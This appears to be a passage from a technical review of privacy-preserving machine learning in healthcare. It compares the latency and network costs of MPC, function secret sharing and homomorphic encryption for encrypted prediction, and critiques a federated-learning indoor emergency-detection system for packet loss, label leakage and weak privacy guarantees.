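When a hospital and a model owner use MPC for encrypted prediction, the patient's doctor has to wait for the cryptography each time. This lets the hospital use another organisation's model without revealing the patient's data, while the owner keeps the model secret. PriMIA, the framework for chest X-rays, supports encrypted prediction as well as protected training.

Newer systems are fast on high-end GPUs. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses function secret sharing, in which two servers each hold part of a function instead of part of a number. Each server applies its part to the same masked input and gets a share of the result. With one high-end GPU in each server, a language model took about 0.55 seconds to process 32 tokens, 1.15 seconds for 128 and 2.15 seconds for 256. This was 15–29% faster than Sigma, an earlier system of the same kind. The servers exchanged more than twelve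 times as much data for 256 tokens as for 32, so long patient records would take much longer to process over a connection with limited bandwidth.

These times also leave out preparation. The servers need new keys for every prediction and have to generate and store them in advance. A clinic with a steady flow of patients could prepare keys overnight, but an unexpected rush could use them up.

Distance can matter more than computing speed. *Beyond Latency* (2026) compares MPC with homomorphic encryption and treats long-distance connections as the normal case, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 milliseconds on its local network. If a prediction needs 300 sequential exchanges, the network delay is 6 milliseconds locally and 21 seconds over the long distance. The long-distance estimates in *FuseFSS* are based on a delay of only 4 milliseconds, which would add 1.2 seconds.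 A 20-second wait might be acceptable for a second opinion on an X-ray, but it would be too long for heart monitoring.

Homomorphic encryption needs far fewer exchanges, because the hospital can send its encrypted data once and receive an encrypted answer, but it requires much more computation. In *Beyond Latency*, each prediction used so much GPU memory that the tests ran only one at a time. A hospital that took part in training can usually avoid encrypted prediction, since it already has the model and can run it on its own computers.

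### A real-time claim in patient monitoring

*Severity-aware hierarchical federated learning for privacy-preserving indoor emergency recognition* (Karthik, Venkatraman and Hemalatha, 2026) describes a system for "real-time emergency detection" in hospitals. A patient holds down a button on a wearable tag, which sends a Bluetooth signal to receivers in different zones. A gateway picks the zone with the strongest signal, and a model trained by hierarchical federated learning classifies the message as normal or an emergency.

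An alert takes at least three seconds, because the patient has to press the button for two seconds and the gateway then collects reports for another second. In a five-minute test with real hardware, 54% of packets were lost. The average gap between packets was 8.3 seconds, and the longest delay was 31 seconds. These delays come from the radio link and would be the same for any model, so better reception would help patients more than faster training.

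The alert doesn't really depend on the model either, because the tag's message already states whether there is an emergency. The training labels come from that same field. The model reached 99.5% accuracy, but Karthik and colleagues found that it relied heavily on a sequence number recorded only for emergencies. Without the sequence number, time and user ID, a simpler model did no better than chance. When they trained the same kind of simpler model with all the fields on the earliest 70% of the data, it was 57% accurate on the rest.

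The system uses neither DP nor secure aggregation, and Karthik and colleagues say that keeping data local is not a formal privacy guarantee. The main experiment had only one client per zone, so each zone's "sum" was a single client's update. Masks would add very little time, since each of the three clients, with 150,849 parameters, would generate fewer than half a million mask numbers per round. But masking within a one-client zone would hide nothing, so the zones would have to aggregate together.
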